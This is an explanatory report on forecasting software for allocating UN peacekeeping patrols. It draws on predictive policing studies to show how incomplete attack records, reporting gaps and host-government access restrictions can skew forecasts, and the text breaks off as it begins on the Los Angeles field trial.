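# Feedback loops and displacement when AI allocates protective patrols in conflict zones

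## How patrols to protect civilians are allocated, and where forecasts come in

Patrol allocation means deciding which places a limited number of patrols visit, and how often. A peacekeeping mission with orders to protect civilians has far fewer patrols than there are places where armed groups might attack, so allocating patrols also means choosing who gets protection. Commanders have traditionally relied on experience, local warnings and the record of recent attacks. Researchers and some United Nations (UN) officials now propose adding software that uses past attacks and other data to forecast where the next attacks are likely. Police forces have tried something similar in cities, known as predictive policing. Their experience points to three dangers: the historical records may be biased, the patrols may distort the records used to direct them, and the violence may move elsewhere.

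### The mandate and the patrol

UN peacekeeping requires that the parties to the conflict consent to the mission, that peacekeepers be impartial, and that they use force only to defend themselves or the mandate (the task the Security Council has authorised). Member states restated these principles in the United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2026). Protection of civilians entered these mandates in 1999. Duursma, Bara and colleagues (2023), in *UN Peacekeeping at 75*, trace the usual wording to the mission in Sierra Leone, which the Council told to protect civilians under imminent threat of physical violence, within its capabilities and areas of deployment. Because the duty applies only where troops are deployed, whoever decides where to station them also decides, in effect, which civilians the mandate covers.

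Peacekeepers with such a mandate seldom use deadly force and mostly patrol. In August, MONUSCO (2026), the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), reported that Nepalese peacekeepers at Fataki, in Ituri province, patrol the main roads and at-risk areas day and night, often with the Congolese army, and visit more distant villages to talk to residents and local officials. In September, MONUSCO (2026) reported that Bangladeshi troops around Bayoo, in the same territory, go out with Congolese soldiers every day to watch over schools and the areas most exposed to attack. These patrols are meant to deter attacks, on the theory that a visible armed presence makes attacking riskier for an armed group.

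MONUSCO's *A Beni, James Swan insiste sur la protection des civils* (2026) reports that the mission's head, James Swan, counted some 4,900 joint patrols with the Congolese army around the town of Beni between January and September 2026, or about 18 a day. Swan gave the figure while discussing repeated attacks by the ADF, a rebel group, in the same province, and it does not show whether the patrols went to the right villages at the right time. The right place to patrol can also change within weeks. In August, residents around Fataki and Bule were going back to their fields. On 18 November, heavy fighting broke out around Bule and a nearby displacement site that holds roughly 70,000 people, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026).

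### How a mission learns of an attack, and who decides

For most of their history, peacekeeping missions had no unit whose job was to analyse threats. In 2005 and 2006 the UN's peacekeeping department introduced two. The Joint Operations Centre follows current events and compiles the daily reporting. The Joint Mission Analysis Centre (JMAC) analyses longer-term security and political conditions for the mission's leaders.

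Both now work with a common database, the Situational Awareness Geospatial Enterprise, or SAGE. According to Duursma and Karlsrud's *Predict and prevent*, mission staff in the field log each incident through a web form, and the Joint Operations Centre maintains the database. Entries include killings, abductions, hijackings, protests, troop movements and signs of rising tension. Before SAGE, each part of a mission tended to keep its own list of largely the same incidents and send its superiors a daily written report, from which a computer could not easily count incidents.

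An incident enters such a database either because a patrol comes across it (a discovered incident) or because someone tells the mission about it (a reported incident). Missions have put effort into gathering reports. Since 2010 the mission in the DRC has employed Community Liaison Assistants, local civilian staff who work beside the troops and collect information on threats. They also run alert networks, giving phones and call credit to trusted contacts in the villages. Outside the UN, researchers use mostly news and other public reports to compile event data, which are lists of violent incidents with the date, place, perpetrator and number of deaths. All of these records have gaps, which are unlikely to be random.

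Analysts advise the military command, which decides where to send patrols. A force commander sets priorities, and lower-ranking officers turn them into patrol plans based on the roads, fuel and troops available. The host government may also restrict where patrols can go. Duursma and colleagues report that in the Central African Republic and Mali, government forces and the Russian Wagner Group systematically kept peacekeepers away from mining sites and prevented them from investigating alleged atrocities, restrictions that a better forecast would not have removed.

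Warnings also get lost inside the mission. In June 2020 the mission in Mali introduced a tracking form on which every component had to enter what it had done about each warning. The form let supervisors see whether anybody had acted.

These arrangements form a loop. A mission records attacks, someone uses the record to forecast where the danger lies, commanders allocate patrols accordingly, the patrols have some effect on the violence, and the mission records what happens next. Today the forecast is mostly an analyst's judgement. Software would change only that step, and it would depend on all the others. If the record leaves out certain villages, the forecast will tend to leave them out too. If patrols discover incidents that would otherwise go unreported, the places they already visit will look more dangerous than places nobody visits. If patrols prevent attacks, a place that is quiet because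 of them will look like one that does not need them. And if the attackers move elsewhere, a fall in violence where the patrols go is little evidence that anyone is safer.

### Where peacekeepers go without an algorithm

Any forecasting system has to improve on how commanders already allocate patrols. Most research has data only on where the bases are, but *Tracing the Footsteps of Peace* (Abbs and Duursma, 2024) uses the locations of actual patrols. These come from reports that the Joint Mission Analysis Centre of the joint UN and African Union mission in Darfur, in western Sudan, compiled between January 2008 and April 2009. Patrols often stayed close to base, but many went far out, to places with armed clashes and attacks on civilians.

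This is evidence against the common complaint that peacekeepers never leave their compounds, at least for one mission over sixteen months. But patrols record what they come across, so when a mission's own reports supply both the routes and the record of violence, the two will overlap to some degree even if commanders choose routes without knowing where violence occurs.

Hultman and Corsant-Colat (2025), in *Being Present Where It Counts*, avoid that problem but use a coarser measure. They divided the African countries that hosted a mission with a protection mandate between 2012 and 2022 into grid cells about 55 km on a side. For each cell and month, they counted the peacekeepers shown on UN deployment maps and, using public event data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, the civilians whom armed actors had deliberately killed. They then asked whether recent killings in a cell made reinforcement,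 meaning a new base or more troops at an existing one, more likely there than in the country's other cells. Their model also accounted for terrain, travel time to the nearest city, population and rainfall, since a mission may stay away from a place just because it is hard to reach.

Killings made reinforcement more likely, but the researchers found only 398 reinforcements in the whole period, or roughly three a month across all missions. They judge this to be far below the number of times the threat to civilians rose. Even in the worst-hit cells, the probability of reinforcement was small enough that the scale of their chart for killings by non-state groups ends at 4 per cent. Their map also shows some cells with heavy violence and no peacekeepers, and others with many peacekeepers and little violence. Deployments to the second group may have been wasted or may have prevented violence, and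 the researchers acknowledge that where prevention works, "there is nothing to observe".

The response was weaker when the killers were state forces. An earlier study of the years 2000 to 2011 had found missions less likely to deploy where government troops were killing civilians. Hultman and Corsant-Colat suggest that their result differs partly because they counted reinforcements of existing bases as well as new ones. The weaker response is probably political, since a mission needs the host government's consent to stay, and confronting the army is riskier for it than confronting an armed group. Joint patrols with the army, which are common in Ituri, must make it even harder to protect civilians from state forces, because a village that fears the army has little reason to welcome a patrol that arrives with it. An algorithm that used past deployments as a guide to where protection is needed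 would mistake missions' reluctance to confront the army for a lower risk to civilians.

The study tracks where troops are based, not where they patrol, and it misses the temporary bases that missions set up to reach remote areas. It still gives a fair idea of how quickly missions react. In the Central African Republic in 2017, attacks on civilians were concentrated in the centre-south, and the UN mission eventually strengthened its bases there. The study describes the mission's early strategy as mainly reactive and says it tried to place forces ahead of trouble only later. Some of the delay has nothing to do with foresight. Peacekeepers lose access to remote areas in the rainy season, when roads deteriorate and killings by non-state groups increase. Commanders are also careful because of attacks on peacekeepers, which killed nearly 33 a year on average in this period.

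### What forecasting promises

Forecasts are appealing because troops might arrive before an attack. Lazicky (2017) makes an early and clear version of this argument in a policy brief that criticises the missions' existing warning systems on three counts. Analysts have to summarise many written reports in very little time. They rely heavily on current levels of violence, so they may miss dangers that build up for other reasons. They also hear mostly from areas where the UN has staff or local contacts.

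Lazicky divided the DRC, the Central African Republic and Somalia into cells of 50 by 50 km and predicted which would have at least one attack on civilians in 2016. The predictors included income, food security, migration, the number of ethnic groups, conflict in neighbouring areas, terrain, and the distance to borders, cities and precious commodities. Of three statistical methods, the lasso, a form of regression that drops predictors contributing little, best predicted whether an attack would occur. Lazicky then compared the machine-learning approach with a model that simulated the existing system using only past violence and a few measures of social cohesion. The machine-learning approach performed better in all three countries.

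It is less clear how much this proves, because the system that did worse was a simplified model and no human analyst took part. Real analysts know things that are in neither dataset, such as that a local commander has just changed sides. The brief reports accuracy "within conflict areas", which appears to mean the share of violent cells that each system caught. That measure ignores false alarms, which use up patrols. The forecast also covered a whole year, and many of the predictors, such as terrain or the distance to a border, hardly change. They can help to tell a dangerous district from a safe one, but a commander who already knows the dangerous districts wants to know where violence is likely next week. Each cell also covers 2,500 square kilometres and may contain dozens of villages.

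Under the plan in Lazicky's brief, people would still make the decision. Mission analysts would enter data from aid organisations into a dashboard, receive a rating such as low, moderate or high for each area, and check it against reports from the community networks.

Duursma and Karlsrud, who study peacekeeping, argue for what they call predictive peacekeeping. They define it as using tools to forecast where and when armed violence will take place, and changing mission leaders' decisions based on those forecasts, above all decisions about where to send people. They think some of the expert assessments already in use are very good and want software to supplement them. Their main argument is that SAGE has turned prose reports into the structured data that machine learning needs.

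Duursma and Karlsrud also describe what could go wrong. Units gain status by passing information up to the leadership, so they do not always share it with each other. Wider sharing makes leaks and hacking more likely. Staff who rely on a screen may lose the local knowledge that comes from talking to people, particularly when budget cuts have already reduced those contacts. The data will probably be better near bases than far from them. Warnings also help only if someone acts on them, and Duursma and Karlsrud cite an inspection that found missions took 2.8 days on average to react to attacks on civilians. A forecast might shorten that delay if the troops were in the wrong district, but it will not if the cause is bad roads or hesitant commanders.

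Forecasting for patrols does not require machine learning. Duursma and colleagues describe how staff of KFOR, the international force in Kosovo, used ordinary weather forecasts for the coming week or two to work out where water would run short, because shortages often set off conflict there. They sent patrols to check those places and could then, ideally, send water tankers before violence broke out. Unlike most risk scores for grid cells, this forecast was based on a cause that people understood and pointed to a remedy other than more soldiers.

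### What is in use in 2026

No peacekeeping mission is publicly known to let an algorithm assign its patrols. Peacekeepers use the UN's Unite Aware platform to log incidents and to plan and follow patrols in real time, according to UN Peacekeeping's website. The platform consists of the SAGE database, a patrol-planning application, maps and live dashboards, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UNDC Digital Transformation Expo Peacekeeping*. During 2026 the UN has been extending it to the missions that still lacked it, including the one in the DRC. The project description in the United Nations' *Enhancing Situational Awareness in UN Peacekeeping (Phase 2)* mentions training, better analysis and links to other data systems, but no forecasting component.

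AI projects in UN peace operations have mostly aimed to make better use of existing data, improve workflows and share information faster, according to the Challenges Forum's *Leveraging new technologies to enhance effectiveness and efficiency of peace operations* (2025). One tool transcribes and translates local radio for the missions in the DRC, the Central African Republic and Lebanon. Another project mapped how floods in South Sudan displaced people and led to violence. The closest project to a forecast for patrols is a research collaboration that the UN's Operations and Crisis Centre and ETH Zurich began in December 2021 to combine SAGE records with machine learning. It started as a pilot because SAGE was not designed for that use. United Nations University's *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention* (2023) proposed testing predictive models in a controlled setting before the UN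 approved them for wider use.

Still, automated allocation would be a small step from here. The incident database and the patrol planner already sit on the same platform, and a ranked list of cells could easily be added between them. The International Peace Institute (2023) complained that the UN's peacekeeping department too often deploys new tools before working out how they might help protect civilians. A forecast could well be introduced the same way, as another map layer that busy officers gradually come to follow.

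Conflict forecasts are publicly available. The best-known public system is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, which Uppsala University helps to run. It publishes monthly forecasts of conflict deaths for countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for grid cells about 55 km across. Its main series has covered fighting that involves a government, which only partly overlaps with attacks on civilians. If a militia massacres a village without meeting any soldiers, the deaths may not appear in that series at all.

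No single figure sums up how accurate such systems are, and the most obvious one, the share of correct forecasts, is misleading. A country the size of the DRC has roughly 940 cells of 50 by 50 km. Suppose that 40 of them see an attack in a given month. A forecast of "no attack anywhere" is right for 900 of the 940 cells, or 96 per cent, but is useless. A commander with enough patrols for 40 cells needs to know how many of the 40 top-ranked cells turn out to be violent, and how that compares with a simpler method. If a list of last month's violent cells would have identified 25 of the 40, a model that identifies 27 has added two. Forecasts would be most useful where they are hardest to make. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh write that predicting the start of conflict in previously peaceful countries is "extremely hard", a problem they tried to make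 progress on using the text of 3.8 million newspaper articles. Forecasting is easier where fighting is already under way, but there the commander probably knows about the danger too.

The biggest change in the past few years has been the fall in troop numbers. The UN had almost 77,000 uniformed peacekeepers in May 2023. In the United Nations' *Implementation of the recommendations of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2025), the Secretary-General counted just over 61,000 peacekeepers in 11 missions by October 2025, and wrote of complex mandates with "ever-decreasing resources". The two counts may not cover exactly the same staff, but the number has clearly fallen. The large mission in Mali closed in 2023, and the one in the DRC left South Kivu province in June 2024. The mission in Western Sahara shut down on 31 October 2026, and the force in Lebanon, with around 7,500 peacekeepers,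 is due to cease operations at the end of the year, according to Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping chief warns of ‘security vacuum’ as Blue Helmets leave Lebanon* (2026). The Western Sahara mission monitored a ceasefire, so its closure takes few patrols away from threatened villages. But the remaining missions are short of money, and the Institute for Security Studies' *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver for Africa* calls the funding crisis chronic. With fewer patrols, each decision about where to send one matters more, and it becomes easier to sell software that vendors say will get more out of them.

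### Predictive policing

Police forces have a longer record with this kind of software. Predictive policing means using past crime records to forecast where crime will occur and sending police there. Some forces have also scored individual people, but the forecasts that resemble a mission's problem are about places. A widely used method is the self-exciting model, which seismologists developed for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Its premise is that one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while, perhaps because the burglar comes back or tells a friend. The American company PredPol sold a version of it that divided a city into boxes about 150 metres on a side. For box *n* at time *t*, the expected number of crimes per day is

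$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

The first term, $\mu_n$, is the background rate of the box. The sum runs over all earlier crimes on record there, at times $t_i$. Each adds an amount that starts at its largest and fades at rate $\omega$, and $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. With $\theta = 0.3$ and $\omega = 0.1$ per day, a burglary today raises the expected rate by 0.03 crimes a day, and half of that increase is gone after a week. Other versions extend the effect to neighbouring boxes, weakening with distance. Before each shift the software ranks the boxes by $\lambda_n$, and officers spend their spare time in the top ones.

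A conflict cell of 50 by 50 km covers as much ground as about 110,000 of these boxes, so a police car can watch its target in a way that a peacekeeping patrol cannot. Both kinds of forecast nevertheless share the weakness that they leave out incidents nobody recorded. The formula, for example, sums only over crimes on record.

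## What attack records leave out

Like PredPol's formula, a conflict forecast can count only what is on record. For any district, the number of attacks a forecaster can expect to find on record is

$$R = A \times p$$

where $A$ is the true number of attacks and $p$ is the probability that an attack enters the record. If $p$ were the same everywhere, forecasts would come out too low but would still rank the districts correctly, and a commander with few patrols mainly needs the ranking. The trouble starts when $p$ differs from one district to another.

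Suppose that a remote district suffers 40 attacks in a year and a district near the provincial capital suffers 25. In the remote district, news of 60 per cent of attacks gets out, someone is willing to report 60 per cent of those to the mission, and staff confirm 70 per cent of the reports. About 25 per cent of attacks, or ten, therefore enter the record. Near the capital the three figures are 90, 80 and 85 per cent, so about 61 per cent of attacks, or 15, enter the record, and the less violent district ranks first. A commander who divides ten patrols in proportion to the record will send six near the capital and four to the remote district. Dividing them in proportion to actual attacks would reverse those numbers.

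In general, a less violent district 2 overtakes a more violent district 1 when

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} > \frac{A_1}{A_2}$$

In the example, an attack near the capital is about 2.4 times as likely to be recorded as one in the remote district, while the remote district has only 1.6 times as many attacks.

More data of the same kind would not help. Ten years of records would show about 100 attacks in one district and 150 in the other, and the forecaster would only assign more confidence to the wrong ranking. The usual check, which compares a forecast with the following year's records, would not reveal the error either, because those records have the same gaps. A human analyst working from the same list would make the same mistake. The error arises before any patrol has followed a forecast, although patrols can then widen the gap.

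### Drug arrests in Oakland

The best-known evidence from a city is *To predict and serve?* (2016) by Lum and Isaac, who both worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Nobody has a complete list of a city's crimes, so they chose drug offences, for which a national health survey offers an independent estimate. They combined the survey with a simulated population that matched the residents of Oakland, California, demographically, and estimated how many drug users lived in each square of the map.

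Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and mostly followed population density, but the police department's drug arrests for 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely poor and non-white areas. Those neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

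PredPol's defenders objected that the company does not forecast drug crime or use arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included drug incidents that had not led to an arrest, and that drug crime was the case where an outside comparison existed. Critics also pointed out that the survey estimate places drug users at home, though they may buy and use drugs elsewhere. Lum answered that about 65 per cent of the incidents involved possession and that most drug use happens indoors. This does not show where dealing takes place, but people's movements around the city seem unlikely to turn a fairly even spread into a 200-fold difference.

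For peacekeeping, the bigger limitation is that drug use rarely has a victim who calls the police, so police discover nearly every recorded drug offence themselves. Victims or witnesses report most other crimes. They account for around 80 per cent of crime reports, and police at the scene for about 6 per cent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Attacks on villages are more like burglary than drug use in this respect, because there are usually survivors who could report them.

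### Victims' reports in Bogotá

Victims' reports depend less on where the police go, but they can still mislead. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) uses a survey in which Bogotá's chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of a crime that year and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across districts.

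The survey contains a real case of the reversal described above. In the district of Usaquén, 18 per cent of residents had been victims, the highest rate in the city, but only 13 per cent of them had reported it to the police. In Kennedy, 13 per cent of residents had been victims and 28 per cent of them had reported it. The police would therefore know of about 2.3 victims per 100 residents in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy.

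To test how such records affect forecasts, Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes at the rates the survey gave for each district, then deleted crimes at random until only each district's reported share was left. They fitted a self-exciting model, the type PredPol uses, once to all the crimes and once to the reported ones. Each day the model picked 50 squares of one square kilometre as hot spots. With the complete data, it picked about the right number in every district. With the reported crimes, it picked only 20.4 per cent of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén and 126.1 per cent in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 per cent of victims report, needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A much simpler method, a moving average of past counts, produced similar distortions, so a better formula would not have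 solved the problem.

The study shows how far reporting gaps of a realistic size can shift a forecast, even under favourable conditions, since the forecasting model had nearly the same form as the process that generated the crimes. It does not measure how badly Bogotá's police allocate their patrols, because the crimes were artificial and the survey recorded where people live, not where the crime happened. Knowing the reporting rates helped little. When the researchers divided each forecast by the district's rate, the number of hot spots per district came out about right, but the model often picked the wrong squares, because a district average does not show which blocks report few of their crimes. A mission with survey figures for each province would have the same difficulty with villages.

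Crimes in wealthy areas may also be missing from the record. Usaquén is among the wealthiest districts of Bogotá, and the researchers suspect that part of its low reporting rate is due to its many burglaries and thefts, which victims may consider too minor to report. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated several ways of allocating police in Baltimore and found that some sent the larger share of officers to White neighbourhoods. The study treated police records as complete, so it does not show whose crimes are missing from them.

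### How much misrecording matters

A few missing crimes may make little difference to a model's estimates. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, Brantingham (2018) tried to find out how many must be missing before the estimates change noticeably. Brantingham, who co-founded PredPol, was thinking of officers who downgrade a burglary to vandalism because of who the victim is, or upgrade an offence because of who the suspect is. Brantingham simulated 620 crimes at a single location using known values of $\mu$, $\theta$ and $\omega$, deleted between 2 and 20 per cent of them at random, and refitted the model. Brantingham then compared the change in the estimates with the variation among five simulations with no crimes missing.

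The effects of deleting less than about 20 per cent of crimes were mostly hard to tell apart from that normal variation, while added crimes made a noticeable difference from about 5 per cent. This is reassuring for a police force that misrecords a few offences fairly evenly, but much less so for Bogotá, where between 67 and 87 per cent of victims did not report, or for a war zone.

The test also covers only one location, so it cannot show how missing records affect the ranking of districts. If every district lost the same share of its crime records, whether 20 or 80 per cent, the ranking would on average stay the same, but it changes when one district loses more than another. Brantingham acknowledges that random deletion is not realistic and that places close to the cut-off for a patrol are more sensitive. A bias from a reporting gap can do harm even when it is smaller than the normal variation,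 because it works against the same district every time, while normal variation favours different districts from month to month.

### Attacks that never reach the news

Event data come mostly from the news, so many attacks enter the record only if a journalist hears of them. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) compared media reports with military records from Afghanistan, which Weidmann says contain almost all insurgent attacks. Most of the attacks did not appear in the international news, and those in places with mobile-phone coverage were more likely to appear than those in places without it. *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) cites Weidmann's figure for 2008, when international news covered only 28.5 per cent of the deadly attacks that insurgents initiated.

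Weidmann studied phone coverage because earlier research had found more violence in African areas that had it, which could mean that phones help rebels organise. In Afghanistan, the same association appeared among attacks reported in the news but not in the military's fuller list. A forecasting model trained on news reports, with phone coverage as a predictor, would therefore predict more danger in villages with coverage and steer patrols towards them. Distance to a city, which Lazicky's model used, could mislead in the same way, because it may affect both the violence and the chance that anyone reports it.

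The military's list is a good standard for insurgent attacks, but not for violence by the forces that compiled it. Weidmann, writing for Good Authority, considered the recorded locations reliable because they came from GPS, but noted that soldiers could have listed dead civilians as insurgents.

Some attacks are missing because of the datasets' rules for what to include. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose data Hultman and Corsant-Colat used, lists only events in which somebody died, and only for conflicts or armed groups that reach 25 deaths in a year. The other large public dataset, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project (ACLED), has no such minimum and includes events without deaths. If militiamen loot a village and kill nobody, the attack can appear in ACLED but not in UCDP. A district can therefore look calm in one dataset and dangerous in the other without either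 team having made a mistake, so a mission that buys a forecast should ask which dataset the forecast uses.

Researchers from HRDAG have tried to measure how many killings go unrecorded by comparing several lists of victims. Vesco and colleagues summarise two of these studies. In Syria, the lists were more complete for some places and periods than for others, partly because human rights groups could work more easily in territory held by one side. A rise in recorded deaths might mean only that more people were documenting them. In Colombia, up to 30 per cent of the killings of trade unionists between 1999 and 2008 went unreported. The unreported share is probably higher for farmers in remote villages, because trade unionists belong to organisations that keep track of their members.

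Even when an attack is recorded, the death count is often too low. Vesco and colleagues asked the people who compile the UCDP data how many deaths they thought had really occurred in an event, given the number recorded. For an event with one recorded death, their answers implied under-reporting of around 100 per cent, which appears to mean a true toll about twice as high. For an event with 100 recorded deaths, the figure was around 30 per cent. These are informed estimates rather than body counts. If they are right, a forecast of deaths will understate the danger most in places with many small attacks.

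Vesco and colleagues cite research which found that reports from outside the media cover additional events and reduce the bias. Language models should also help, because they can read far more local news, in more languages, than human coders can. But attacks that nobody described to anyone will still be missing.

### What Darfuris did not tell the mission

A peacekeeping mission has its own staff in the field, so it does not have to rely on the news. Müller and Bashar (2017), in *‘UNAMID Is Just Like Clouds in Summer, They Never Rain’*, examined how well that worked in Darfur. In 2015 Bashar, who had once worked for the mission, interviewed 53 Darfuri refugees in two camps in eastern Chad. Many people in the camps had fled during the months covered by the incident database of the mission's Joint Mission Analysis Centre, whose reports Abbs and Duursma used to trace patrols.

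These people had left mostly because of robbery. Twenty of the 53 named repeated looting on the roads as a main reason for leaving, often together with raids on shops, farms or animals, and another 24 said that looting and banditry had contributed. Several had stopped farming because armed herders took or trampled the crops. One man recalled that the government and the rebels fought every month or two, while looting could happen every day. A forecast of battles or killings would have missed most of what made his village unsafe. The mission's database did include many carjackings of the mission's own vehicles, which it could easily learn about.

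Only 13 of the 53 refugees had ever met mission staff or attended a meeting with them, and 27 thought doing so would put them in danger. They feared whatever they said would reach Sudan's National Intelligence and Security Service. One sheikh had spoken to mission staff at home with nobody else present, and later found that his interrogators knew every detail. Some refugees believed the mission passed on the information, while others suspected the interpreters. The mission held public meetings in markets to ask about security, but one refugee said nobody could tell the truth there because plain-clothes agents were probably listening.

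Some of what people told the mission never reached its database. In parts of Darfur, the mission's human rights staff gathered quite comprehensive information but did not pass all of it on, either because sharing it was too dangerous or because they could not confirm it with more than one source, as UN missions require. Both precautions are sensible, but they exclude the most incidents in places where people are most afraid.

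The interviews cannot show how large the gap was, because Müller and Bashar did not match the refugees' accounts to entries in the database. The sample is also one-sided. Bashar reached the refugees through camp leaders, and the refugees all identified as "African" in Darfur's political sense of the word. None blamed the rebels for any violence. The sample also leaves out people whom the mission had protected well enough to stay at home. Several refugees remembered an attack on the mission that apparently took place in 2007, when an earlier African Union force was still in charge. But the fear of informers is specific enough to take seriously, and it would lower $p$ in any country where the security services watch who talks to peacekeepers.

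Trust has a similar effect in cities. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research which found that residents report more crime when they regard the police as just and legitimate, and that this matters more than whether they think the police are effective. Akpinar and colleagues mention a study of Milwaukee, where residents, especially in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crimes after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. If villagers respond to abuses by soldiers in the same way, reports will fall just when the danger rises. Greater trust can also increase reports when crime has not risen. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which simulates crime policy in Bolivia, allows for this effect in police records after reforms that make people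 trust the authorities more. A mission that wins people's confidence in one district may therefore receive many more reports of incidents there, which a forecast would count as a surge in violence.

### Violence by the host government

When the attackers are the government's own forces, the government can also keep peacekeepers away. *Access Denied* (Rahn, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, collects the restrictions on peacekeepers' movements that the UN reported for 15 missions between 2000 and 2023. Restrictions increased in areas where government forces attacked civilians, but rebel attacks had no such association. Rahn counts more than 4,000 restrictions in Sudan alone, and at one point Eritrea was refusing access 10 to 12 times a day. An official with the mission in South Sudan said that supplies and visas stopped whenever the mission published a human rights report that the government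 disliked.

Rahn also examined where 12 missions in Africa were based between 2000 and 2012. Peacekeepers were more likely to deploy to areas whose population was politically aligned with the rebels than to areas aligned with the government, and they came in larger numbers and stayed longer. This held whether or not anyone was attacking civilians there. Rahn attributes the pattern to governments, which welcome peacekeepers where their presence hampers the rebels and keep them out where they might witness or restrain the army.

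The figures on restrictions are also incomplete. They come from the Secretary-General's reports, which include a refusal only if peacekeepers tried to go somewhere and the mission chose to report that they were refused. Rahn argues that missions learn to anticipate refusals and avoid confrontation. If so, the most tightly closed districts may show few restrictions. But a mission may also try harder to reach a place after the army has attacked it, which would produce more refusals even if the government's policy had not changed. The data do not clearly separate these explanations. The difference hardly matters for a forecast, because in either case the patrol does not arrive and the mission discovers no incidents there.

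Reports from other people are also scarcer. Vesco and colleagues cite a study of the Libyan revolution which found that newspapers in non-democracies ignored government atrocities and over-reported those by rebels, while newspapers in democracies did the opposite. In Sudan, critics accused the peacekeepers of censoring their own reports on abuses. Governments sometimes admit to killing civilians. Gibilisco and Steinberg, in *Strategic Reporting*, explain this with a formal model in which a government decides whether to disclose such killings while an independent organisation may investigate them. In a district it has closed to outsiders, a government presumably faces little threat of investigation and so has little reason to disclose.

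Police records have a milder version of this problem, because the police compile them and have an interest in what they show. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, point out that many American predictive policing systems use data from periods of documented racial bias or unlawful conduct by the police. Akpinar and colleagues note that some officers have discouraged victims from filing complaints to keep serious crime figures low.

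If the records include 60 per cent of rebel attacks but only 20 per cent of army attacks, forecasting software will in effect count three army attacks as one rebel attack. Missions respond more weakly to killings by state forces, and a forecast based on such records would make that weaker response look justified.

### Massacres and smaller attacks

A defender of these forecasts can reply that large massacres usually do become known, and that those are the attacks a mission most needs to prevent. There is a good reason to expect this. Suppose that each death has a 10 per cent chance, independently of the others, of leading someone to tell the outside world. An attack that kills $n$ people then enters the record with probability

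$$p(n) = 1 - (1 - 0.1)^n$$

If each death in a district has an independent 10 per cent chance of being reported, and one reported death is enough for an attack to be recorded, a single killing has a 10 per cent chance of being recorded and a massacre of 20 people has an 88 per cent chance. In a better-connected district, where each death has a 25 per cent chance of being reported, the figures are 25 per cent and almost 100 per cent. Single killings are therefore 2.5 times as likely to be recorded in the better-connected district, while massacres of this size are only slightly more likely to be.

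Weidmann relied on the same idea, assuming that an attack with 20 dead would make the news with or without phone coverage. If so, a false association between phones and violence should weaken as attacks get larger, and it did when Weidmann re-examined the earlier African study. This result fits the assumption but doesn't prove it. The beliefs of UCDP's staff also support the assumption, although they concern the death tolls of recorded events rather than events missing from the records.

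The argument fails when one cause stops all the witnesses from reporting, because their chances of getting word out are then no longer independent. The cause can be a closed road, a dead phone network or an army cordon. Allegations of a mass rape in Tabit, North Darfur, emerged in 2014, but Müller and Bashar note that the authorities prevented the mission from investigating them in detail. The argument is therefore most convincing for large killings by rebels or militias in places that survivors can leave and outsiders can reach. It is weaker for large attacks by government forces, and it does not cover looting, abductions, arrests, most sexual violence or killings of one or two people at a time.

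People may also know that a massacre happened without knowing the date and place, which a forecast needs. Vesco and colleagues give the example of the Rwandan genocide, where mass graves provide information on how many people died, but UCDP cannot always link the dead to particular incidents or perpetrators. Those deaths can appear in a national total but be missing from the grid cell where they happened. Massacres are also rare. Most cells have never had one, so anyone forecasting where the next will happen has to rely mainly on smaller attacks, which are most often missing from the record.

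## What field trials of predictive policing found

Several police forces have run trials to find out whether forecasts made from incomplete records are still good enough to help. The results are easy to misread because they concern three different questions: whether the forecast was accurate, whether officers followed it, and whether crime fell as a result. An accurate forecast has no effect if officers ignore it, and a police car may prevent thefts on a busy street regardless of how the street was chosen.

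| Place | Was the forecast accurate? | Did officers follow it? | Did crime fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, 2013 | More than an analyst's | Not tested | Not tested |
| Los Angeles, 2011–2013 | More than analysts' | Yes, in their spare time | Perhaps, but with no proven advantage over analysts' maps |
| Shreveport, 2012 | Partly, but it told officers little they did not know | At first, then much less | No detectable difference |
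| Philadelphia, 2015–2016 | More than chance | Partly, where a car had no other job | Perhaps, for property crime and marked cars |
| Plainfield, 2018 (ordinary use) | Very few forecasts came true | Hardly | Not tested |

All of these checks count only crimes that the police knew about, so they would not reveal that a forecast underestimates crime in a district like Usaquén in Bogotá, where few victims report it.

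### Los Angeles and Kent

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known trial, which compared the self-exciting model behind PredPol with the police's own crime analysts. Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol, and two of them had founded it. For each shift, the model and an analyst separately predicted which 20 boxes would have the most crime.

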